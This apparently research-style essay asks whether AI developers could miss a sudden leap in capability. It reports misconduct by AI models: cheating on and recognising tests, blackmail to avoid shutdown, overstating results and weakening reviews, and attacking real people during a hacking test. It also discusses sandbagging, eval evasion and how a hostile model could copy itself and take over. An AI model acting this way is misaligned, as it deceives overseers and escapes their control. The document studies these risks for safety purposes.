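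Changing the scaffold moved Opus 4.6 from just under the eight-hour mark to well past forty hours. That is about a fivefold difference in human working time, or some fourteen months of progress at METR's rate. With the better scaffold, Opus 4.6 even beat the 399-fold speed-up that its much stronger successor, Claude Mythos Preview, got with the standard one. Anyone who looked only at the standard results would have thought Opus 4.6 was worse at this than the older Opus 4.5, which had reached a 252-fold speed-up.

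This is a single test, and Anthropic knows about the gap because it tried both scaffolds. But a company can't try every scaffold on every test, and new models often work best with tools that nobody has built yet.

Limits on time and computing power have a similar effect. Outside testers who gave Mythos Preview research tasks had so little time that it could run only a few experiments. In hacking tests, its results were still improving when it reached the testers' token limit. It failed to take over a simulated industrial network within that limit, and nobody knows whether it would have succeeded with ten times as many tokens. Anthropic describes both sets of results as lower bounds.

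Some tests are faulty. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its software had been limiting models to 200,000 tokens of context even when they could use a million. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and updated the scores, but its conclusions stayed the same. It also found that the grading for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, had marked some correct solutions as wrong. Staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to solve. According to AISI, they found out when the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert by running code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's testing systems.

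A weak model and a superhuman one would both score zero on an impossible test, so the test could hide an increase in capability of any size. But developers tend to notice a zero, especially if earlier models scored higher. A fault in the test is more likely to go unnoticed if it lowers an extraordinary score to roughly what they expected.

Scores can also be too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model, when tested on finding obscure facts on the web, sometimes worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Mythos Preview found two new ways to cheat on Anthropic's research tests, and the company excluded those attempts from the scores. Staff who often see inflated scores could come to assume that any startling result is an error or a trick, and so miss a real leap in capability.

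### Saturated tests

Anthropic used to rely on its automated research tests to rule out dangerous ability, because a model that failed them presumably couldn't speed up AI research very much. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them. The main exception was a test of writing a compiler, a program that translates code, where it scored 77%, below the 90% mark that represented forty hours of human work. Anthropic now reports the tests only to compare models, and has dropped tests whose scores are capped because recent models all do about equally well on them.

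These tests are saturated, meaning that models score so high that developers can no longer use the results to tell them apart. Near the top of the scale, a small step on a chart can represent a much larger improvement than the same step in the middle. If each question is treated as an opponent under the chess rating formula, a model gains about 7 rating points by improving from 50% to 51%, and about 122, or seventeen times as many, by improving from 98% to 99%.

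A score of 100% sets no upper limit on the estimate of a model's ability. Mythos Preview solved each of 35 Cybench challenges in all ten of its attempts. If the 350 attempts were independent, its true failure rate is probably below 0.9%, which puts it at least 825 rating points above the average challenge. Its score would be the same if it were 2,000 or 5,000 points above.

A company can respond by combining many tests. Anthropic used results from about 300 models on hundreds of tests to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model on a single scale. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, and its estimated ability appeared to be above the earlier trend, though with a wide margin of error. The researchers could tell that the company's progress had sped up but not by how much, because their estimates of the recent pace ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier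 pace, depending on where they split the trend.

Anthropic therefore relied more on its staff's opinions. It surveyed 18 people about whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions this time. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of technical staff, the share of all technical staff who thought the model could already do the job might have been anywhere from less than 1% to about 27%.

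Anthropic reached this conclusion mainly because its staff had used the model heavily and it didn't seem close to replacing researchers, particularly senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and watching how their research went. Anthropic admits that it is hard to show others the basis for the judgement, because the model does so well at the well-defined tasks that make good tests.

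Anthropic did publish some examples of the model's failures. In one, a user asked about a rule in Anthropic's own programming interface, and the model confidently gave two contradictory explanations. It ran a test only when the user asked, and that single test showed that the rule didn't exist. Such mistakes are decent evidence that the model wasn't ready to run a research programme by itself. They are weaker evidence about its highest abilities, since a person who is careless about small facts can still be brilliant at something else. Anthropic argues that better elicitation wouldn't generally remove the mistakes, because several full-time employees had been working on them for months.

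In the same document, Anthropic acknowledges that late in the evaluation it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and of trusting too much in its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, refers to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The company thought that these errors posed no significant safety risk with this model, but that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

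If a model gets perfect scores on a developer's tests, the developer will probably realize that the tests are too easy but have to guess how far the model's abilities exceed them. Saturated tests alone are therefore unlikely to convince a developer that a superhuman model is ordinary. Anthropic partly avoided this guesswork by moving to real software, where there are always harder flaws to find.

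### Abilities nobody tested

Developers usually begin with a list of possible disasters and design tests for the abilities each would require. Anthropic's list includes chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a misaligned model, and automated research. If an ability isn't needed for any disaster on the list, developers may not test for it, and the first evidence of it may come from someone using the model for another purpose.

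Developers often write a test for a capability or failure only after discovering it. Opus 4.6 helped Anthropic and Mozilla find security flaws in the Firefox browser. Only after that did Anthropic turn exploiting those flaws into a standard test, which it could then give to Mythos Preview. After incidents with a model designed to work for long periods, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures its staff had seen. It found that improving the model's performance on those tests also made the model safer in real use.

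OpenAI's experience also shows that a test can be too short to reveal an ability. It concluded that useful tests should last as long as the model's real work, because a series of actions can cause harm even if each one looks acceptable. A two-hour test can't show what a model can do in two weeks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* warns that ordinary tests may also miss kinds of misbehaviour that first appear in a new model, so the developer discovers them after release. It proposes taking the beginnings of real conversations with a recent model, removing identifying details, and simulating how the new model would handle them. This method covers existing uses of AI better than uses nobody has tried yet.

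How large a leap developers could miss depends on how closely abilities go together. Anthropic's single scale works as well as it does because models that are better at one thing are usually better at others. If a model became vastly better at everything, at least some of the hundreds of tests would probably show it. But a leap in one narrow skill could be very large and go unnoticed until someone asked the model to use that skill. For the accident scenario, the skill would have to matter a great deal by itself, such as breaking into computer networks, which companies now test for.

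### Growth between tests

Suppose an ability doubles every D months and the developer tests for it every T months. Just before the next test, the ability will have grown by a factor of

2^(T/D)

since the last one. The following table gives this factor for METR's six-month doubling time and for two faster rates.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
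|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.12 times | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.41 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

At METR's rate, a model that could handle eight-hour tasks at its last test would handle tasks of about eleven hours three months later. For a developer that tests every three months to miss a tenfold gain, the length of task the model can handle would have to double about every four weeks. Testing every few months is therefore fairly safe while progress is steady, but it becomes dangerous if AI research speeds up a great deal or the model has changed in some fundamental way.

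The formula uses a trend across many models, but a single model can improve much faster during training. The version of AlphaGo Zero that went from a rating of 2400 to 4000 in 25 hours gained an average of 64 points an hour. If its developers had tested it every six hours, each checkpoint would have had an expected score of about 90% against the previous one. If they had tested it once a day, the expected score would have been 99.99%. A language model takes far longer to train, but the time between tests of its checkpoints matters for the same reason.

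Thorough tests are usually slow, so they are harder to run often. For Mythos Preview, the biology trials with human experts and volunteers took so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier checkpoint than the final model. It used automated tests to check that the two had comparable abilities. This is sensible, but if the model improved after that checkpoint and the automated tests didn't detect it, the slow trials could miss the improvement too.

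Different kinds of error can multiply. If weak elicitation makes the longest tasks a model can complete seem a fifth of their true length, and the last test was three months ago, the developer underestimates that length by a factor of about seven. At METR's rate, that is seventeen months of progress.

### Use before testing ends

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before publishing the model's system card. Early training results had suggested that the model would be very capable, so before giving staff access, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which it had never done with an earlier model.

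At METR's rate, AI improves by about 17% in six weeks, so internal use doesn't conceal much growth. But if a model has already made a leap in capability, internal use gives it a chance to act before the tests are complete, and in the Sable story one night is enough. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview for coding, research, model training and security, sometimes without frequent human involvement. It concluded that it couldn't rely on the model's limited permissions alone to rule out any of the six routes to harm it was considering.

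Companies' internal safeguards may also be weaker than those on their public products. In an interview with Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, Alan Chan, lead author of the paper on intelligence explosions, and the researcher Sam Manning warned that companies have often not put internal safeguards in place. OpenAI had to pause internal use of its long-running model after the incidents and rebuild the safety system. It did not yet have suitable tests when the incidents happened, but employees noticed them and the company was still able to stop using the model.

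### Models that suspect a test

The failures described so far don't require the model to have bad intentions. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes it is or may be in a test, might also behave differently for the testers.

By late 2026, models commonly recognized when they were being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to act rather than what it can do. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that the firm Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is testing them.

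The 96% figure shows that the model could distinguish tests from real work only if it suspected a test much less often during real work. If it also considered the possibility in 80% of ordinary tasks, its suspicion would multiply the odds of a test by only 1.2, compared with about 19 if it did so in 5% of them.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave differently. Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which read some of a model's internal activity, to look for cases where recognising a test influenced a specific choice. It found such influence in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts from its automated alignment tests, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says almost nothing about how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether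 it got better or worse.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the more widely available version of the same model, cheated in 34% of attempts when given an obvious opportunity. The rate fell to 7% when the first line of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same change lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of such tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, which at first looked like real progress. After testing it on a more ordinary task, peralice tentatively concluded that it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days, and the largest effect comes from one situation chosen because it was likely to show a difference.

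In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, however, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. So a model might also do worse on an ability test because it has misunderstood what the testers want, without intending to hide anything.

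Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is the only failure described here that could plausibly hide a leap as large as Sable's across many tests. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting it. To conceal its ability, a model would have to underperform consistently in every test, in its daily work, and during training, where developers reward high scores. It would also have to be misaligned already and good at deception. The second link in the accident scenario therefore depends on the third, because harmful aims make the developer less likely to notice the leap.

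Anthropic did not think Mythos Preview was good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. It reasoned partly that earlier models, including Opus 4.6, couldn't have hidden harmful aims through so much use, and nobody had seen signs of any. The process used to train those models therefore seems to produce models without harmful aims. But Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the increase in ability was larger than usual. A developer would need the argument most after a leap like Sable's, but it would be even weaker then.

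In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), an OpenAI researcher who has worked on AI for more than fifteen years thinks models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that developers are losing the ability to test how they act when they believe nobody is watching. The researcher expects developers to build situations in which a model seems to gain new freedom, but expects the model to recognise the trick and behave well. The researcher fears that we may already have reached the highest level of capability at which evidence of good behaviour can be trusted. If so, slowing down to do more testing would achieve less than people hope, because the tests would keep producing reassuring results.

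The statement is more about what models want than what they can do, so it doesn't show that companies will misjudge their models' abilities. It is also hard to disprove, because the author expects misleadingly good results whether or not the models are safe. But bad results can still be informative. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's hacking tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real.

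### Why a very large leap would be hard to miss

A developer would miss a huge leap only if many kinds of evidence were wrong at once. If a company has five independent ways of detecting a leap, and each has a 20% chance of failing, all five would fail together about once in 3,000 cases. Most of the faults described above affect only some of the evidence. For example, even if a scaffold had a bug, an engineer could still notice that the model had done a month's work in an hour.

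The methods could also all fail for the same reason. If there is a 2% chance of this, on top of the chance that they all fail independently, the overall chance of missing the leap is just over 2%, more than sixty times the chance from independent failures alone. This could happen if a model concealed its ability everywhere, or if the leap happened while nobody was testing and harm followed before anyone looked.

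Continuous monitoring makes the second possibility less likely. Anthropic tests several checkpoints of each model and watches for suspicious behaviour during reinforcement learning. It had signs that Mythos Preview was unusually capable before giving the model to its staff. But this monitoring is incomplete. A check meant to find training tasks that reward cheating caught many but missed others, and Anthropic hasn't measured how effective the check is.

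Heavy use by staff is probably the best protection against an honest mistake. Anthropic expects that any narrow ability strong enough to transform its research would be obvious to staff who work with the model. Staff's early claims about Mythos Preview's research were too generous, which suggests that overestimating the model was a bigger problem than overlooking what it could do. But people can use only the abilities a model shows them, and much of its work may now go to other AI systems instead of a person.

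Outside testers bring their own tasks and have less reason to believe the company's account. METR, the research group Epoch AI and several government organisations examined Mythos Preview before its release. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Another outside group tested an early version of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine learning problem. They found that it rediscovered four of the five main ideas, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but that it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

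These testers depend on the developer for access, and some had to test an early version of the model in too little time. They also lack some of the most useful evidence. OpenAI points out that companies usually can't share users' conversations for privacy reasons, so independent researchers seldom see how a model behaves in actual use.

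## What would turn a surprise leap into a catastrophe

If a developer unknowingly trains a far more capable model than it intended, a catastrophe will follow only if the model also has harmful aims and can pursue them against everyone who would want to stop it. Developers train every model to behave well. If that training worked on the last model, they might reasonably expect it to work on the next, unless the leap in capability itself makes the training fail.

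### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argued that a leap in capabilities would undo a system's alignment, because its abilities carry over to unfamiliar situations better than the good behaviour its developers have trained into it. He expects this leap, which he calls a "sharp left turn", to come when some team's AI eventually masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without special training for its most impressive feats. People reached the Moon in much the same way, without many generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

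His main analogy is with human evolution. Apes that felt hunger and enjoyed sex left more descendants, though no ape could work out how a meal would affect the number of its grandchildren. Humans can work this out, but they still eat because they enjoy food, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

Soares thinks many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan well, because those lessons have a simple logical structure, like arithmetic. But good thinking is useful for almost any goal, so nothing comparable leads the system to adopt the goals its developers prefer. A system is also more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody switches it off. The better it reasons, the more likely it is to see that a trained habit of accepting shutdown gets in the way of its goal.

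He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games. The systems follow English instructions, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system suddenly becomes far more capable. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that training still works, because accurate beliefs help with every task. But the training to accept shutdown fails, and the system deceives the company when deception is useful. None of this requires AI to improve itself, since humans outdo every other animal even though they understand their own minds too poorly to redesign them.

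Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, who work on AI safety, divided the argument into three claims:

1. An AI's capabilities generalise to many areas for which nobody trained it. In stronger versions of the claim, this happens in all areas at once, or in an abrupt transition.
2. Alignment methods that worked on earlier systems fail during the transition.
3. People can't prevent this, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice but can't find a solution in time.

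The accident scenario needs an abrupt transition that people don't notice. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this could happen if a system improves steadily at many skills but is held back by lacking one. For example, it might not understand its own place in the world, including how its developers train and use it. Once it understands this, it can make plans that draw on everything else it has learned. Or a system might keep notes for itself and learn from them faster than training changes its weights, much as human culture has changed faster than human genes. Methods that adjust the weights would then have less influence on what the system becomes.

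Soares concedes that people who doubt his argument now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because he expects little further warning. He doesn't count correct answers to moral questions as evidence either way, since a system can understand people's values without sharing them. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't specify them in advance. AI has become much more capable since 2022, and this should count as some evidence against his argument. Anyone who took the threatening messages from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the stronger models that have behaved better as evidence to the contrary. Soares agrees that developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee problems and change the training.

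### Why Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to be ruthless

Steven Byrnes expects someone to discover a brain-like algorithm, and he thinks it would produce harmful aims as well as the leap. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that, without some future conceptual breakthrough, such an AI would not be even "slightly nice" and would pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether people, including its own programmers, live or die.

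He explains this with what he calls Approval Reward, the part of human motivation that makes people feel good when others approve of them. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he writes that humans have it, arguably except for some sociopaths. Language models show some of the same behaviour because they learned largely by imitating people. An AI that learned by trial and error would not pick it up by imitation, so someone would have to work out how to build it in.

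Shapira writes in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* that he sought out Byrnes partly because his own coding agent had stayed friendly and open to correction. That doesn't change Byrnes's forecast, because he expects a different kind of AI to cause the trouble. But for the same reason, however well language models behave, their behaviour can't be strong evidence against the forecast.

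Language models may not be safe from the same problem, because developers increasingly train them to get results as well as to imitate human writing. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* describes a hypothetical model whose written reasoning is about as clever as that of a person with an IQ of 160. By chance, some of its attempts reach the level of someone with an IQ of 200, and others only 120. Reinforcement learning favours the cleverest attempts, but the model has almost no human writing at that level to imitate. According to the essay, after a huge amount of such training the model's friendly character probably would not resemble that of a person who had learned in the ordinary way. If a leap came from a large increase in reinforcement learning, the same training might weaken the habits the model had learned from people.

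Byrnes also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. One argument is that it is usually easier to judge whether a result is good than to achieve it, so a model might understand what people want well before it could do much harm. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI, and he ends up mostly pessimistic. The accident scenario fits the pessimistic assumption better, since people can't supervise a model properly if they badly misjudge what it can do.

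### How far alignment training carried over in 2026

Developers can already test whether good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, though not yet across a leap in ability. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which in fictional dilemmas sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

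Examples in which a human faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice worked equally well with a twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit, whereas training on near copies of the test had not improved models' behavior in audits generally. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Misconduct was 19% without the last step of preparing the examples, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

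These results count against the idea that trained restraint is always shallow. But Soares predicts that such restraint will fail when ability rises sharply, and these experiments changed the models' behaviour without making them much more capable. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods will work on stronger models. They haven't seen the methods become less effective, but think it possible.

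In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less encouraging result from an experiment in which training for ability came after the alignment material. The researchers took a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose to behave well, a second on documents in which AIs chose to behave badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training. The copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but their average scores did not differ significantly when they worked as agents. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour.

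The two studies used different documents and different training afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct answers. A developer that thought it was training an ordinary model would presumably include safety training, which would put it in a better position than in OpenAI's experiment. But if a leap came mostly from rewarding correct answers, the model might lose good habits it had learned earlier in training.

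*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also found that two models with the same alignment training could acquire different values if they had earlier trained on different documents about how they should behave. Soares would expect good behaviour in training not to fully determine a model's goals, but the result also gives developers a way to influence those goals.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which suggests that some fixes still work after a moderate increase in size. However, the larger models already existed, and the agents worked on failures that researchers knew how to measure. A model produced by a surprise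 leap might fail in ways that nobody has written a test for.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was more pessimistic in December, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers have less evidence of why it behaves well when it does. Lindsey's view is compatible with the results from May, when the most obvious training had also carried over badly. Some methods work much better than others, but developers can't yet tell in advance how far the good ones will carry over.

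People even disagree about how well current models behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher evhub calls most of them pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that overstate their achievements and play down problems. When these models ask other AIs to review their work, they sometimes give instructions that make the reviews much less critical. Redwood tentatively attributes this to a learned habit of playing down problems, which would mean that bad habits carry over too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces real break-ins by its models partly to a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

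Faults like these would be more dangerous in a more capable model, but they differ from a desire to take over. A model that cuts corners to finish a job has no obvious use for power once the job is done. A takeover would more likely come from a model with a lasting aim that more power would always help it achieve. The studies of 2026 don't show that ordinary training produces such an aim, but they don't rule out that it would after a leap in capability.

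*Returning to ARC* gives a reason to worry more about large steps than small ones. It warns that methods of preventing malicious behaviour may all fail together, at some unknown point when people can no longer recognise such behaviour even if an AI points it out. Suppose this point is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten ordinary steps of AI progress. One step then has a 10% chance of crossing it. A leap equal to five steps has a 50% chance, and developers can't check for signs of trouble partway through, as they could between ordinary steps.

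### What a hostile model would still need

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Carlsmith criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and proposes controlling both what AIs want and what options they have. A model with imperfect aims may be safe enough if it has no good opportunity to act on them. A surprise leap makes controlling options harder, because the model may have some that its developer doesn't know about.

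Still, a hostile model would start out as software on computers that other people control. To overpower humanity, it would need time before people shut it down, chips to run on, access to systems outside the company, and some way to act on the physical world.

A model might be able to copy itself fairly easily. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which a connection of one gigabit a second can transfer in a little over two hours. Running the copy is harder. It needs at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, and far more to do a lot of thinking. Sable's unmonitored copy has only a hundredth of the GPUs Sable had on its first night, so it would need 67 days to do as much thinking as Sable did that night. A model that stays in its developer's data centre keeps access to its chips, but the developer can still turn them off.

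A model could partly make up for its lack of a body by earning or stealing money and paying people who don't know they are working for an AI. But power stations and chip factories depend on skilled workers and on suppliers in many countries. A model that harmed too many of these people before it could replace them would lose the electricity and spare parts it needs.

New technology usually requires experiments as well. Suppose a project would take a human team ten years, eight of them spent thinking and two waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the thinking in three days but still has to wait two years. In general, if thinking takes up a fraction f of the original time and an AI does it s times as fast, the whole project goes

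1/((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If f is 0.8, the project can never go more than five times as fast, however quickly the AI thinks.

### Whether intelligence can get round the obstacles

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think obstacles like these would save anyone from a superintelligence. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they write that they wanted Sable's story to show how many options an escaped AI would have. If the AI can find routes people can't imagine, blocking the ones they can imagine may achieve little. They also point out that experts can badly misjudge how close a technology is. In 2021 some said that AI wouldn't master human language any time soon, and ChatGPT appeared the next year.

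Soares considers the objection that a government or other large organisation would already have a slightly weaker AI that could stop the stronger one from taking over. He replies that, in the one real example of intelligence developing, humans sharply outperformed all other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. He mentions the usual objections to this comparison, including that humans may have got ahead by inventing culture, which AI can't invent a second time, but does not argue the point further.

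Human history shows that intelligence can overcome severe physical limits, but it is little guide to how fast. Our species existed for roughly 300,000 years before anyone built an aeroplane, and building one took many experiments. An AI could start with everything people have written down, so it would need far less time, though probably still some. People would also have slightly less capable AIs to defend them, whereas other animals had no slightly less clever humans on their side.

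Much depends on how far intelligence can replace experiments. If the AI in the ten-year project needed only a tenth of the waiting, it would finish in about eleven weeks instead of two years. That seems more plausible in fields with good theories and simulations than in biology. A model might also be able to achieve its goals without new technology, through hacking, fraud and blackmail. The need for experiments would then give people hardly any protection.

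Any delay from physical bottlenecks helps only if people use it to respond, which requires someone to notice the danger soon enough, even if the developer missed the original leap. Nobody stops Sable during its months of preparation, because nobody knows what it is doing.

### How far ahead the model would have to be

The time available to a hostile model depends partly on its lead over the next-best system. Suppose a leap lets it complete tasks four times as long as its closest rival can. At the rate of progress METR has measured, the rival would catch up in about a year. It would catch up sooner if the new method leaked, and later if the model sabotaged its competitors, as Sable does. Without sabotage, a three-year plan would probably fail, but a three-week plan might succeed before any rival came close.

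The level of ability a model reaches matters more than the size of the leap. Imagine that the software used by banks, hospitals and power grids has 100 serious flaws. The best AI available to defenders can find the 60 easiest to find, and defenders have fixed all of them. One company's model could find only the ten easiest, but a surprising training run raises this to 50. The model now finds five times as many flaws as before, but defenders have already fixed them all. If defenders had fixed only the 40 easiest, the model could exploit the next ten and do serious damage, but defenders could also find and fix those ten.

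Now suppose another company's model goes from finding 60 flaws to finding 90. This is a much smaller proportional gain, but the model can now find 30 flaws that no defender can. After an attack, the defenders might not know how the model got in, and even if they closed that route, it could use another.

Even then, defenders might recover. They can disconnect machines, restore backups and learn about a flaw by studying the attack. Thirty software flaws also don't give anyone control of armies or the food supply. But to recover, defenders would need some advantage other than their skill at finding flaws, such as an off switch that the model can't reach.

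If capable AI were already widespread, the defenders in this example might have found 80 flaws instead of 60. They would also have AI to watch networks for strange behaviour and help investigate attacks. If a company's model jumped from weak to moderately strong, many other models would already be about as capable.

The same world would give a hostile model more to exploit. It could take over AI agents that already have access to email, code and payments, and its own activity would be harder to distinguish from theirs. It would have more data centres to run on and more automated laboratories and factories to use. If people relied on AI for defence, a way to deceive one widely used model might work on thousands of its copies at once.

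Which effect is larger probably depends on how far ahead the hostile model is. If it is only slightly better than its rivals, thousands of good defenders are strong protection. If it is far better than all of them, more defenders of the same quality add little, but the model can still use the extra machines and access.

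## Systems of 2026 that exceeded their makers' expectations

As far as anyone knows, no company has trained anything like Sable, so nobody can test the whole scenario. But in 2026 several AI systems did things their makers had not planned for. These cases give some idea of how large such surprises can be and how long developers take to notice them.

### The leap in Claude Mythos Preview

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's models were good at finding security flaws in software but bad at exploiting them. Epoch AI explains that a cyberattack needs both skills, because the attacker must first find a flaw and then develop an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to do something the software's makers never allowed. Claude Opus 4.6 had found many flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In March, Anthropic's researchers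 wrote that the model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

The next model was Claude Mythos Preview. Because of early signs in training, Anthropic had arranged a 24-hour alignment review. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

The extent of Mythos Preview's hacking ability seems to have become clear only over the following weeks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 7 April 2026) describes what Anthropic's security testers had found in the previous month. When they repeated the Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partial control in another 29 attempts. They also ran it on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause in each from one to five (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 had reached level three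 once and never gone higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched targets.

The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning. Galvanic's engineers also left their model running overnight, but Anthropic's engineers had asked for the dangerous result and could see that they had got it.

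Carlini and colleagues confirm that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing software. A model can therefore gain a dangerous skill that its developer did not aim for. But this skill was already on Anthropic's list of things to test for.

If the 181 Firefox successes came from the 250 attempts Anthropic describes for this test, the success rate rose from under 1% to about 72%. Under the chess rating formula, that is a gain of roughly 1,000 points, compared with about 709 for o3's improvement on the ARC-AGI puzzles. These figures make the leap look somewhat larger than it was, because nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. They are closer to one discovery made many times than to 181 separate ones. When Anthropic removed those two flaws,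 Mythos Preview still did much better than earlier models. In all, it could exploit four different flaws, whereas Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably.

Outsiders confirmed the leap but described it less dramatically. Epoch AI gathered results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in exploit development. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up when AI's cyber abilities were already improving rapidly. But AISI also found that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. In another outside test, it found no new way out of an isolated computer that had been properly set up and updated.

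Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it gave access to a few organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete attack. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched in April, so a general release would have let attackers look for the same flaws before they were fixed.

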